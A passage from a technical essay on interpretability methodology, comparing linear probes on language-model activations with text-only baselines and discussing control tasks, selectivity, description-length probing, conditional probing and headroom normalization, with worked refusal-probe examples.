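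Some of the lead on Qwen3-1.7B was guaranteed, because the refusal probe did best at the last layer, where a linear probe can always read the model's next word. The refusal probe was largely reading that word. Nearly all of the model's refusals begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff" or something similar, and when Kazei translated the probe's weights into scores for words, the ten highest were all versions of "as".

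Steering supports this reading. Kazei added a vector along a probe's direction to the activations for 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. With a vector roughly as large as the activation, 97% of the replies opened like refusals, but only 30% were refusals. In the others, the model went on to give an answer. Forcing the first word to be "As", without changing the activations, produced refusals in 37% of cases. The probe thus captures information that the prompt baselines miss, but mainly about how the reply opens.

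The labels are another source of uncertainty, because Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers. A stronger model with web search agreed with 87% of the grades. With the stronger model's grades, the refusal probe's margin over TF-IDF fell by about half, from 7.7 to 3.9 points, while the margin for correct answers rose from 6.0 to 9.8. Kazei refitted the TF-IDF classifier for this check but left out the other baselines.

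### Larger margins on other questions

Kazei repeated the test on samples from TriviaQA and PopQA, whose questions are generated from a database of facts. Each comparison used equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers and averaged over 30 random selections of questions. The probe beat the strongest baseline at predicting whether Llama 3.2 3B would answer correctly, by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA. The margins for Qwen3-1.7B were 4.4 and 9.6 points. The margins for predicting Llama's refusals were 18.4 and 25.4 points.

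Llama refuses often on these datasets, and a refusal counts as an incorrect answer, so the probe for correctness might have been detecting refusals. Kazei removed the refusals, and most of the margin remained.

| Answered questions only | Strongest prompt baseline | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 79.2% | +3.3 |
| PopQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 61.6% | 82.4% | +20.8 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 69.4% | +9.4 |
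| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 56.5% | 74.2% | +17.7 |

On PopQA, the probes for Llama and Qwen are only 3 points apart, while the baselines are 14 points apart, so most of the difference in margins comes from how well the question predicts each model's success. This suggests that Kazei is wrong to conclude that Llama's activations are much richer in information about correctness and that a lower baseline does not explain the gap between the models. On TriviaQA, the probes account for slightly more than half of the difference. Llama's margin still shows that a probe can read something in its activations that the text classifiers miss, but not that its activations are several times more informative than Qwen's.

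Having fewer examples could also weaken the baseline, because a word-count classifier needs many examples to learn which words matter. After Kazei removed refusals, Llama had 102 correct and 102 incorrect answers on PopQA, and Qwen3-1.7B had 355 of each. But the larger Qwen3-4B had a margin of only 5.8 points with 129 of each, nearly the same number as Llama had before the refusals were removed. Sample size is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. Qwen may succeed mostly on types of questions with easily guessed answers, which the wording would reveal, but Kazei did not test this.

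Kazei also trained the correctness probe on one dataset and tested it on another, where patterns of wording specific to the first dataset should no longer help. Llama's probe kept 81% of its lead over always guessing the majority class. The probes for Qwen and Gemma did worse than that baseline on average, even though Gemma's had the second-largest lead when trained and tested on the same dataset.

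### Making the comparison fair

Kazei reports the best of 29 probes against the best of four baselines. This favors the probe even when the activations add nothing, because the best of 29 scores benefits more from luck than the best of four. With 784 questions and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of a measured accuracy is about 1.4 points. If all the predictors were equally good and made independent errors, the best of 29 would score about 2 standard errors too high on average, and the best of four about 1. The probe would then appear to lead by about 1.4 points only because more probes were tried.

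Neighboring layers tend to make the same errors, so the actual bias is smaller. Kazei estimated it by shuffling the labels, which makes them impossible to predict, and choosing the best layer as before. The probe was still 0.6 points ahead on average, and at least 1.3 points ahead in one shuffle out of 20. Margins around 1 point could therefore come from this bias alone, while the refusal margins on Qwen and Gemma are far too large to. The bias grows as the dataset shrinks, and with the 153 obscure questions the standard error is more than 3 points.

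Afzal and colleagues face the same problem. They trained a probe on each of 33 layers, reported each probe's test accuracy, and listed the best layers for each dataset. They mention using a validation set to tune the network but not to choose the layer. With 1,000 test problems, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so choosing the best of 33 independent probes would add about 3 points. Three of their six margins before generation are 3.0 points or less. The other three, of 4.6 to 7.3 points, are harder to explain this way.

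Choosing the layer on separate data, as Lugoloobi and colleagues did, removes the bias. In nested cross-validation, the researcher sets aside a fifth of the questions, compares all 29 layers by cross-validation on the other four fifths, and tests only the best layer on the held-out fifth, then repeats this for each of the other fifths. The researcher should also choose among baselines inside this loop. Jung and colleagues used a simpler version. They divided each model's 500 stories into 300 for training, 100 for choosing the layer and 100 for testing, and used the chosen layer for every comparison with the text.

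Both predictors should also use the same split of questions into training and test sets, with near-duplicates in the same set. ConfabQA's questions come from 21 files, many of them built on templates such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in…?", and Kazei did not keep each file's questions in a single set. Kazei expects the resulting overlap between training and test questions to help the text baselines at least as much as the probe, which would make the probe's margins conservative, but did not check this.

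Capacity is harder to equalize. Kazei's pipeline compresses each activation from 2,048 numbers to 16 before fitting the probe, so the probe has only 17 weights to learn, while TF-IDF has one for every word and word pair it keeps. With few examples, the compressed probe is much less likely to overfit. Compressing the TF-IDF vectors in the same way would show how much of the margin comes from this difference. Varying the compressed size from 4 to 64 moved the best accuracies by up to 5 points, which is more than the whole margin for correct answers. In *Knowing Before Saying*, the probe's input has 4,096 numbers per problem, against BERT's 768. Jung and colleagues used the largest embeddings available from their text model, with 3,072 numbers, to narrow such a gap.

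### How strong should the baseline be?

A weak text baseline exaggerates the probe's advantage. If Kazei had used only TF-IDF, the probe's margin for predicting Qwen3-1.7B's correct answers would have been 5.7 points instead of 2.4. Even the strongest of the four baselines is far from the best possible text classifier, and Kazei describes them as probably a lower limit on what a generic text classifier could extract. A fine-tuned encoder might reduce the refusal margins further.

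But a weak baseline is very informative when it does match a more elaborate method. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reexamined experiments that seemed to show language models reporting on their own activations. In one, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" into two groups according to the model's activations, then showed the model some sentences with their groups and asked it to sort new ones. The model did much better than chance, which looked like access to its own internal state.

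Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the vectors the model looks up for each token before its first layer, averaged over the sentence. These averages do not preserve word order, yet the classifiers did as well as the model or better with the same number of examples. In another experiment, the labels described how strongly a model held to a fact when the prompt contradicted it, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. For Llama-3-70B, a classifier that saw only "France" and "Rome" scored 0.50 and 0.55 on two versions of the task, and the model itself scored 0.46 and 0.54.

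The classifiers in that second experiment had up to 450 training examples, while the model saw 30. Singh and colleagues claim only that the input is enough to do the task, not that the classifiers are better than the model, so the baseline may have any advantage that does not involve the activations. Their result shows that a label computed from activations can still be easy to predict from the words in the input. It does not show that any particular probe reads surface features, because it concerns a model's predictions about itself.

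The confound is most extreme when the wording of a prompt perfectly predicts its label. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three public benchmarks, one each for deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type of question came from its own benchmark, so the probe could equally well have been recognizing the benchmark.

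Sahoo and colleagues then removed from the activations whatever a linear model could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy fell to 33.5%, which is chance, and they conclude that its success came entirely from the format. That conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. Removing the benchmark's effect makes the average activation the same for all three benchmarks, and hence for all three types of reasoning. This leaves a linear probe almost nothing to use, so its accuracy would have fallen whether the original difference came from formatting or from different ways of reasoning.

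In one of their simpler checks, Sahoo and colleagues report that a classifier that sees only the number of options is right 33.3% of the time. This is also puzzling, because only the abductive questions have two options and the others have four, so the classifier should be right two thirds of the time. Their experiment does show that a perfect score on such a dataset is not evidence of distinct modes of reasoning. To find out whether such modes exist, researchers would need questions of different types in the same format.

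A strong baseline is also hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a large language model to predict, from the prompt alone, whether a smaller model will solve a math problem, and it predicts as accurately as the probe. The large model may have found a cue in the wording that TF-IDF missed. Or it may have solved the problem, recognized the step where small models go wrong, and predicted the failure from that. In the second case, it has partly reproduced the computation whose result the probe reads. With enough training examples, it could come close to copying the smaller model, and no probe can beat an exact copy.

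The value of a comparison therefore depends on the baseline and on which predictor wins. When a probe only ties with word counts, the simplest explanation is that simple cues are enough to predict the answer. Beating word counts proves much less, because many predictors that read only the text can do that too. A probe that beats a fine-tuned language model has found something quite hard to get from the text, but a tie or a loss leaves the question open.

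The choice of baseline also depends on the probe's purpose. A company that only wants a cheap filter should compare the probe with the best text classifier it can afford. A researcher who claims that the model settles its answer before writing it has more need of the simpler baselines, and a tie between the probe and a large language model weakens that claim only slightly.

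## Could the probe have learned the answers on its own?

A probe that beats every text classifier may still have memorized which kinds of prompt led to which answers, using the activations only to identify the kind of prompt. Researchers test how much a probe can memorize by training it on meaningless labels.

### Random labels that stay the same

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed this test for probes that predict grammar. Their probe predicted a word's part of speech from its activation in ELMo, an early language model. They used a standard collection of English sentences in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech labels.

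To build the control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned each distinct word a random part of speech, drawn with the same frequencies as in the real data. A word kept the same label in every sentence, so "dog" might always be labeled an adverb. They trained a new probe of the same design on these labels and tested it on held-out sentences. Because the labels have nothing to do with grammar, the probe can do well only by learning which label goes with each word. This works on held-out sentences because most of their words also occur in the training sentences.

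Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real labels, the four probes score almost the same. On the random labels, the networks with 1,000 units score more than 20 points higher than the linear probe. Those networks have a million or more weights, while the linear probe has about 46,000. Hewitt and Liang therefore advise caution with large probes, because their success may be weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units fixed much of the problem with almost no loss of accuracy, and so did training on fewer sentences. Dropout, the usual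 remedy at the time, randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, and it did not help. On a harder task, predicting which other word each word depends on, the network with one hidden layer did slightly better on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

### Fifty templates

The same test works for behavior, with a type of prompt in place of a word. The invented refusal probe was right on 90% of 1,000 held-out requests. Suppose that the training and test requests all come from the same 50 templates, such as "How do I make ___ at home?", with 20 test requests from each. For the control task, the researcher flips a coin for each template and labels all its requests "refuse" or "answer" accordingly. If an identical probe trained on these labels is right on 85% of the test requests, the selectivity is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05.

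The coin flips are unrelated to the model's behavior, so the control probe must have recognized the templates and memorized their labels. The real probe could have gotten most of its score the same way if most templates lead mainly to one outcome. But the selectivity of 0.05 does not mean that only five points of the score come from the model's decision, because the control probe has its own weights, and its score shows what this kind of probe can memorize, not what the real probe did. If the decision is easy to read from the activations, the real probe may have used it and ignored the templates, and the selectivity would still be 0.05.

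A linear probe can still memorize the coin flips. Suppose the requests from one template have similar activations, clustered around an average vector. To reproduce the coin flips, the probe needs weights that give each of the 50 averages a score of the right sign. This gives 50 equations with 4,096 unknowns, which have a solution for any set of coin flips unless some of the averages are linear combinations of others. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had to store labels for thousands of words, so its high selectivity doesn't show that a linear probe would be selective on a dataset with a few dozen templates. Compressing the activations first makes memorizing harder. Kazei's probes had only 17 weights, which can rarely fit 50 arbitrary labels.

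Researchers can also keep whole templates out of the training set, as Tsatsos did with types of prompt. Memorizing labels then doesn't help the probe, because it is tested on templates it has never seen. The control task stops being useful too. It labels each new template at random, so every control probe scores about 50%, however much it can memorize.

### Why shuffling the labels is not enough

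A simpler control shuffles the real labels across all the requests. In the refusal example, two requests from the same template then get unrelated labels, so knowing the template no longer helps on held-out requests. The control probe can do no better than predict "answers" every time, which is right 60% of the time. Subtracting this from 90% gives an apparent selectivity of 0.30, six times as high as before, for the same probe. Row-by-row shuffling cannot detect a probe that has memorized the templates, but it can still reveal mistakes in the procedure, such as duplicates shared by the training and test sets, and Kazei used it to measure the advantage of picking the best layer.

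Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, used this kind of control to study geographical knowledge. They trained a small neural network to predict whether two countries share a border from the vectors for their names. With randomly permuted labels, its accuracy was between 49% and 52% for each of six models. The selectivities were all between 0.30 and 0.37. BERT's was 0.34, and Word2Vec, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence, got 0.36. A selectivity as high as BERT's therefore does not require anything BERT computes from context.

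Each country appears in many pairs, so a probe could also learn that Iceland never has a neighbor and apply this to new pairs that include Iceland. Permuting the labels destroys that pattern too, so the control probe's score does not show how much the pattern raises the original probe's score.

The two controls are easy to confuse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs but does not mention that inputs of the same type must share a label. A researcher who followed this description literally might shuffle labels across rows and report high selectivity for a probe that had memorized its templates.

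### Controlling for position

A probe can also exploit a token's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, designed two controls for this. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks, then ran each question again with an instruction to give only the answer. In the second run, they replaced the activation at the last prompt token, in one late layer, with the activation from a reasoning token. They did this for each reasoning token and labeled its activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly, and "failed" otherwise. About 17% of Llama's activations and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

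For each task, a linear probe predicted this label from the activation alone. The probes' average AUROC on held-out questions was 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen. The label records what an activation does when transplanted into another run, not the model's own upcoming answer, but the controls would also work for probes that predict that answer.

Mehrafarin and colleagues found in earlier work that activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by estimating how far along a token is and predicting the usual success rate at that point. In one control, Mehrafarin and Konstas gave all activations at the same position the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang had done for words. In the other, they shuffled the real labels among the activations at each position, which preserves the position's success rate but randomizes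 which questions succeed there.

| Model | Real labels (AUROC) | One random label per position | Selectivity | Labels shuffled within positions | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

With one random label per position, the control probes scored about 0.6, so the activations contain some information about position. With labels shuffled within positions, they scored only slightly above chance, so the positions' success rates predict little. The within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task. The smallest value was 0.042, for Qwen on questions about causes, where the real probe's AUROC was only 0.524. This is good evidence that the probes distinguish activations at the same position.

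Shuffling within groups would also suit the refusal example. The researcher would shuffle the refusal labels among requests from the same template, so that each template keeps its refusal rate. Suppose that, on average, 80% of a template's requests get its more common outcome. A control probe can then be right about 80% of the time by memorizing the templates. A probe trained on the real labels that is right 90% of the time must also use something that differs between requests from the same template. But if the model always refuses or always answers the requests from any given template, the shuffle changes nothing and both probes score the same. No analysis of that dataset could show whether the probe had memorized the templates, and the researcher would need new prompts.

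### Is a probe that memorizes a worse probe?

Pimentel and colleagues object to preferring probes that are bad at memorizing. A probe's average log loss equals the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the activation is known, plus a non-negative error due to the probe's imperfections. The probe with the lowest loss therefore gives the closest estimate of how much information the activations contain, however large the probe is. On this view, Hewitt and Liang were wrong to ask whether the activations encode grammar or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can learn the task from the activations only if they contain the information.

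Pimentel and colleagues also criticize the control task. A lookup table with no trained weights solves it as well as anything can, by giving each known word its training label and each new word the most common label. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favors probes that remember words worse than a lookup table does, although remembering words is part of knowing a language.

The two sides also disagree about what the probes' mistakes mean. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their larger probe often labeled names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural, and suspected that it had learned on its own to combine the capital letter with the final "s". Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probes make fewer mistakes overall, so the simpler ones are more likely to mislead.

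The argument about log loss is correct, but it doesn't address what most people who probe for decisions want to know. The prompt already contains all the information in the activations, so they want to know which information the network has made easy to read, and a probe that memorizes the answers obscures this. The defense of memorization is stronger. If a model really does refuse everything phrased in a certain way, a probe that has memorized this has learned something true about the model.

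### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also distinguish easy labels from memorized ones, but they measure the difference without restricting the probe. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe helps because a label to which it gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to send. Bob does not have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

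In the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a small first block of labels at full cost, then both train the same probe on that block. She uses the probe to compress the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until Bob has all the labels. With *K* possible labels, *n*₁ labels in the first block and a probe *p*ᵢ trained on the first *i* blocks, the total is

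*n*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1).

Suppose 1,000 refusal labels are sent in blocks of 125, 125, 250 and 500. The first block takes 125 bits. If the probe finds a clear pattern at once, it may compress all later labels to 0.4 bits each, for a total of 125 + 0.4 × 875 = 475 bits. A probe that has to memorize templates does worse at first because it has seen too few examples of each. If it uses 0.96 bits per label in the second block, 0.8 in the third and 0.4 in the last, the total is 125 + 120 + 200 + 200 = 645 bits. The two probes are equally good by the last block, so comparing only their final scores would not show the difference.

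In the variational code, Alice does send the probe's weights, and training minimizes the total number of bits for the weights and the labels. A weight takes fewer bits if it can be imprecise, and training drops parts of the probe that take more bits to send than they save on the labels.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The bits in the table are for the variational code, and the online code gave similar results.

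| ELMo activations | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, no context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

Selectivity fails outright in the top row. The vectors there depend only on the word, which is enough for the control task, but the real part of speech sometimes depends on the rest of the sentence. The probe was therefore more accurate on random labels than on real ones, giving a selectivity of −2.6. Even so, the random labels took 64% more bits. The training procedure kept 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for the real labels, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

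The number of bits also depended less on the researcher's choices. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the word vectors. The random labels got higher accuracy than the real ones in eight of them, but the real labels took fewer bits in all ten. Hewitt and Liang had to tune the size of their probes by hand to get a clear difference between real and random labels. But a short code shows only that a strong pattern links the activations to the labels, and anybody might be able to find that pattern in the prompt.

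### When the model helps with the control task

Hewitt and Liang assume that only the probe can learn the control task, since no model could have learned random labels in advance. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption with a method that has no separate probe. They gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by one of its words, and GPT-2 had to continue with a token that stood for that word's part of speech. They kept GPT-2's weights frozen and trained only a prefix of 200 vectors placed before the text. For comparison, they also trained ordinary probes, and they repeated everything on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

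| Method | Trained GPT-2, real labels | Trained GPT-2, random labels | Selectivity | Random GPT-2, real labels | Random GPT-2, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Probe with two layers | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% | 35.76% |

The prefix has the worst selectivity of the three methods because it learned 74.48% of the random labels. But on the random copy of GPT-2, it barely beat always guessing the most common part of speech, which is right 12.58% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the prefix learns little on its own, and that accuracy on a control task depends on both the model's activations and the probe.

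The second conclusion is well supported. If accuracy on the control task depended only on the method, switching to a random model would not have cut the prefix's accuracy from 74.48% to 7.66%. Hewitt and Liang's results also support it. Their linear probe was less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), and they suggested that words are harder to identify from the second layer. The first conclusion is less well supported. A prefix can act only through the network, so it can do little when the network's weights are random. That doesn't show how much it memorizes when the weights are trained, and Li and colleagues say that the contrast needs further study.

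Selectivity is therefore hard to compare between models. If a larger model separates the 50 templates more cleanly than a smaller one, its probe will memorize the coin flips more easily and have lower selectivity, even if both models' decisions are equally easy to read.

### A word detector passes the test

In the invented example, 400 of the 1,000 requests contained the word "weapon", and predicting a refusal whenever it appeared was right 88% of the time. Suppose those 400 requests come from 20 of the 50 templates. On the control task, a predictor that uses only the word's presence must give one answer for those 20 templates and one for the other 30. It does best by choosing the more common coin-flip result in each group, which is right for about 58% of the requests on average. Its selectivity is about 0.88 − 0.58 = 0.30, compared with 0.05 for the probe that was right on 90% of the requests.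 The word detector therefore passes easily, even though it uses nothing from the model.

The probe passes the control task because the task only checks whether it can memorize arbitrary labels, and it is too simple to memorize 50 of them. Random labels are unrelated to both the model's decision and the word "weapon", so a probe that reads either one from the activations will do much better on the real labels. Description length can't distinguish the two either, because a single word that predicts the label and is easy to read from the activations also gives a short code.

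Barez and colleagues still list control-task baselines among the standards for probing research, and they take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But high selectivity does not reduce a risk they warn about in the same survey, that a probe may detect something merely correlated with the property, such as how common a word is instead of its part of speech.

The same question applies to the probes that predict whether an activation will recover the correct answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested them on new questions, so the probes could not have memorized individual questions. But if almost any activation recovers the answer to an easy question, a probe can score well by detecting which questions are easy. Both of their controls randomize the labels across questions, so neither would reveal this. They also found that activations from the same question differ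 in their effects. Turning Llama's activation at the end of the prompt towards the average recovering activation for that question gave the correct answer 80% of the time, against 9% for the average failed one. Shuffling the labels among the activations of each question, which preserves each question's success rate, would help show whether the probes detect this difference or the difficulty of the question.

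## How much of a probe's score is left once the prompt's share is removed?

A control task identifies probes that memorize, but not probes that only detect the word "weapon" in the prompt. To find out whether a probe does more than that, a researcher has to measure how much the activations improve a predictor that already has the word. The simplest method subtracts the baseline's score from the probe's. Conditional probing compares a predictor given the baseline's input with one given that input and the activations. Headroom normalization compares the probe's score with the best achievable score. The same probe can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

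### Subtracting one score from another

Let *B* be the baseline's input, such as the prompt's word counts, and *A* the activation. Score subtraction is

score(*A*) − score(*B*).

Kazei's margins, including the 7.4 points for refusals, are of this kind. They show whether the probe predicts better than the baseline, but they don't measure what the activations contain that the baseline lacks. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a representation that records a word's part of speech only when the word alone does not settle it. Few words are ambiguous, so a probe on this representation would do worse than a baseline that looks up each word. The margin would be negative even though the representation contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

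The hypothetical refusal probe has a similar problem. Its lead over the "weapon" rule would be two points whether the rule also made all of the probe's errors or none of them.

### Giving both probes the baseline

In conditional probing, Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on the baseline's input and the activation, joined into a single vector [*B*; *A*]. They train another on [*B*; 0], where zeros take the activation's place. The result is

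score([*B*; *A*]) − score([*B*; 0]).

The zeros only keep the two inputs the same length, and any constant would work. Because both probes receive the baseline, the difference between their scores doesn't depend on whether the activation repeats the baseline's information or omits it. If the score is the negative of the average log loss, this difference estimates *H*_V(*Y* | *B*) − *H*_V(*Y* | *B*, *A*), the usable information that the activation adds. In theory this is never negative, because a probe can always give the activation a weight of zero.

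In the refusal example, suppose the only information in the activations is the probe's yes-or-no output. The table shows the best possible results using the word, the output, or both.

| | All the probe's errors are also the rule's | The two never err together |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: word / verdict / both | 88% / 90% / 90% | 88% / 90% / 90% |
| Log loss in bits: word / verdict / both | 0.53 / 0.46 / 0.45 | 0.53 / 0.46 / 0.22 |
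| Score subtraction | 0.07 bits | 0.07 bits |
| Conditional probing | 0.07 bits | 0.31 bits |

When the two never err on the same request, they agree on 780 of the 1,000 requests and are right every time they agree. A predictor with both inputs can therefore be certain about those 780 and has to guess only on the other 220. Conditional probing measures this gain as 0.31 bits. Accuracy doesn't reflect it, because the predictor with both inputs is still right on only 900 requests.

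Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on grammar, using a word's vector before the network adds any context as the baseline. In ELMo, subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about the part of speech for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The information lost in the second layer was mostly about the word's identity, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected, and much less of it came from context. The pattern was stronger in RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers. Subtraction suggested that information about the part of speech fades in the later layers, but only the part that the word itself supplies fades.

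Researchers can also apply the method to a model's behavior. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) uses sets of four physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. It calls a set sensitive if changing the detail cut the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave to the correct answer by a factor of 1.65 or more. On 135 sets, a linear probe at the pre-generation position predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.760. A TF-IDF classifier reached 0.651, so the probe's lead after subtraction is 0.11.

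Mishra and colleagues also trained a classifier on the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, which measures how unsure the model is about its next word. This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.727, which cut the probe's lead to 0.03 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.14). Adding activations to a combination of nine measurements, such as entropy and prompt length, raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for this gain just includes zero.

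These stronger baselines use entropy, which comes from the model's own output, so a near tie with them doesn't show that the probe reads the prompt's wording. It suggests that much of what the probe detects is also reflected in the model's uncertainty. The gain of 0.067 may also overstate what the activations add. The nine measurements together did worse than entropy alone, even though they included it, and a poorly fitted baseline leaves more for activations to add. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) documents this effect in probes that detect wrong answers. Removing some signals from the baseline could increase the gain from activations while making the combined predictor worse. The paper therefore recommends reporting the baseline's score, the probe's score, their combined score and the gain together.

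### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The size of a gain also depends on how much there was to gain. Garg therefore places a probe's *R*² between two reference points. The ceiling, introduced earlier, is the highest *R*² that the full input allows. The floor is the highest *R*² that a declared set of simple inputs *O* allows:

floor = 1 − (average variance of *Y* for given *O*) / (total variance of *Y*).

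The normalized score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

share = (*R*² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of 32 simulated studies of the same effect. Each study reports an estimate and its sampling variance, the noise expected from its limited sample. The true effect also varies between studies, and the transformer has to infer this hidden variance from how widely the estimates scatter, because the correct weight for each study is 1/(sampling variance + hidden variance). The probe predicts the logarithm of the total weight. The simple inputs are the sampling variances, and the full input adds the estimates. Because Garg generated the data, he could compute both reference points exactly.

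On data like the training data, the probe's *R*² was 0.64, the floor 0.01 and the ceiling 0.82. The probe recovered

(0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.63 / 0.81 = 78%

of the headroom. Garg then made the studies much noisier. The probe's *R*² fell to 0.40, the floor rose to 0.09 and the ceiling fell to 0.47, so the share became

(0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.31 / 0.38 = 82%.

The raw score fell by more than a third, but the share changed by no more than the variation between training runs. The activations still held most of what could be inferred from the noisier data.

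With linear probes, the conditional gain over the sampling variances fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The activations did add less, but this figure doesn't show that there was less to add, so conditional probing alone would have suggested that the activations had deteriorated. Garg also combines the two methods by dividing the conditional gain by the headroom, and this ratio was 95% both before and after the change.

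The share stayed stable even though the model's prediction error rose twelvefold. Before the change, the error was 3% above that of an ideal estimator that is told the hidden variance, and afterward it was about twice the estimator's error. Some of that gap is unavoidable because the model has to infer the hidden variance, but the probe's score does not measure how much.

The normalization can also bring different scores close together. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, and got an *R*² of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the probe recovered 57% of the headroom on the first and 52% on the second.

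### Two ways to run out of headroom

Suppose the label depends on the simple inputs *O* and a hidden variable *Z*, and the rest of the input, *X*, gives evidence about *Z*. The headroom is how much that evidence can add. Garg proves that the headroom can vanish for two reasons.

In weak target sensitivity, the label barely depends on *Z*, so the floor rises to the ceiling. If a change of one unit in *Z* changes the label by at most *L*, which may depend on *O*, then

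headroom ≤ average of *L*² · Var(*Z* | *O*) / Var(*Y*).

In weak identification, the label may depend heavily on *Z*, but *X* reveals little about it, so the ceiling falls to the floor. If *M* is the most that *Z* can change the label, and *I*(*X*; *Z* | *O*) is the information (in nats, each about 1.44 bits) that *X* gives about *Z* to someone who already has *O*, then

headroom ≤ *M*² · *I*(*X*; *Z* | *O*) / (2 Var(*Y*)).

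In the experiment with the noisier studies, the ceiling fell by 0.35 while the floor rose by only 0.08, so weak identification was the main reason the gap between them narrowed.

For refusals, the hidden variable might be whether a request has a harmful purpose. If a model refuses exactly the requests that contain "weapon", the purpose makes no difference to the label, and the word alone gives a floor of 1. A perfect probe on this data could be reading the word or a judgment about purpose that happens to coincide with it, and we can't tell which from its score.

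When a model always picks its most likely next token, the prompt determines the answer, so the ceiling is 1 and the headroom disappears only if the floor rises to meet it. When the model samples its answers, the ceiling drops as they get closer to coin flips, so the probe's share of the headroom can be weakly identified even when the floor is low. In the earlier example, where half the prompts got "yes" in 70% of samples and the rest in 30%, the ceiling was 0.16. If word counts reach 0.14, a probe with an *R*² of 0.15 recovers half the headroom and one with 0.16 recovers all of it, but that 0.01 difference could easily come from picking the layer that happened to score best.

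### Four published claims against the text alone

Garg also computed floors for four influential studies of what language models represent. The probes in these studies predict the locations of places, the state of an Othello board, the truth of statements and the attributes of users, rather than a model's own answer. The floors come from predictors trained on the same examples as the probes but without any language model. For three of the studies, these predictors use counts of short sequences of letters or words. The ceiling is 1 for Othello because the moves determine the board. Garg could not estimate the ceiling for the other studies and also set it to 1, which can only lower a positive share.

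| What the probe predicts | Text-only floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide (*R*²) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Coordinates of US places (*R*²) | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Coordinates within New York City (*R*²) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
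| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| User's age group | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11% |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 27% |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −24% |
| User's socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 14% |

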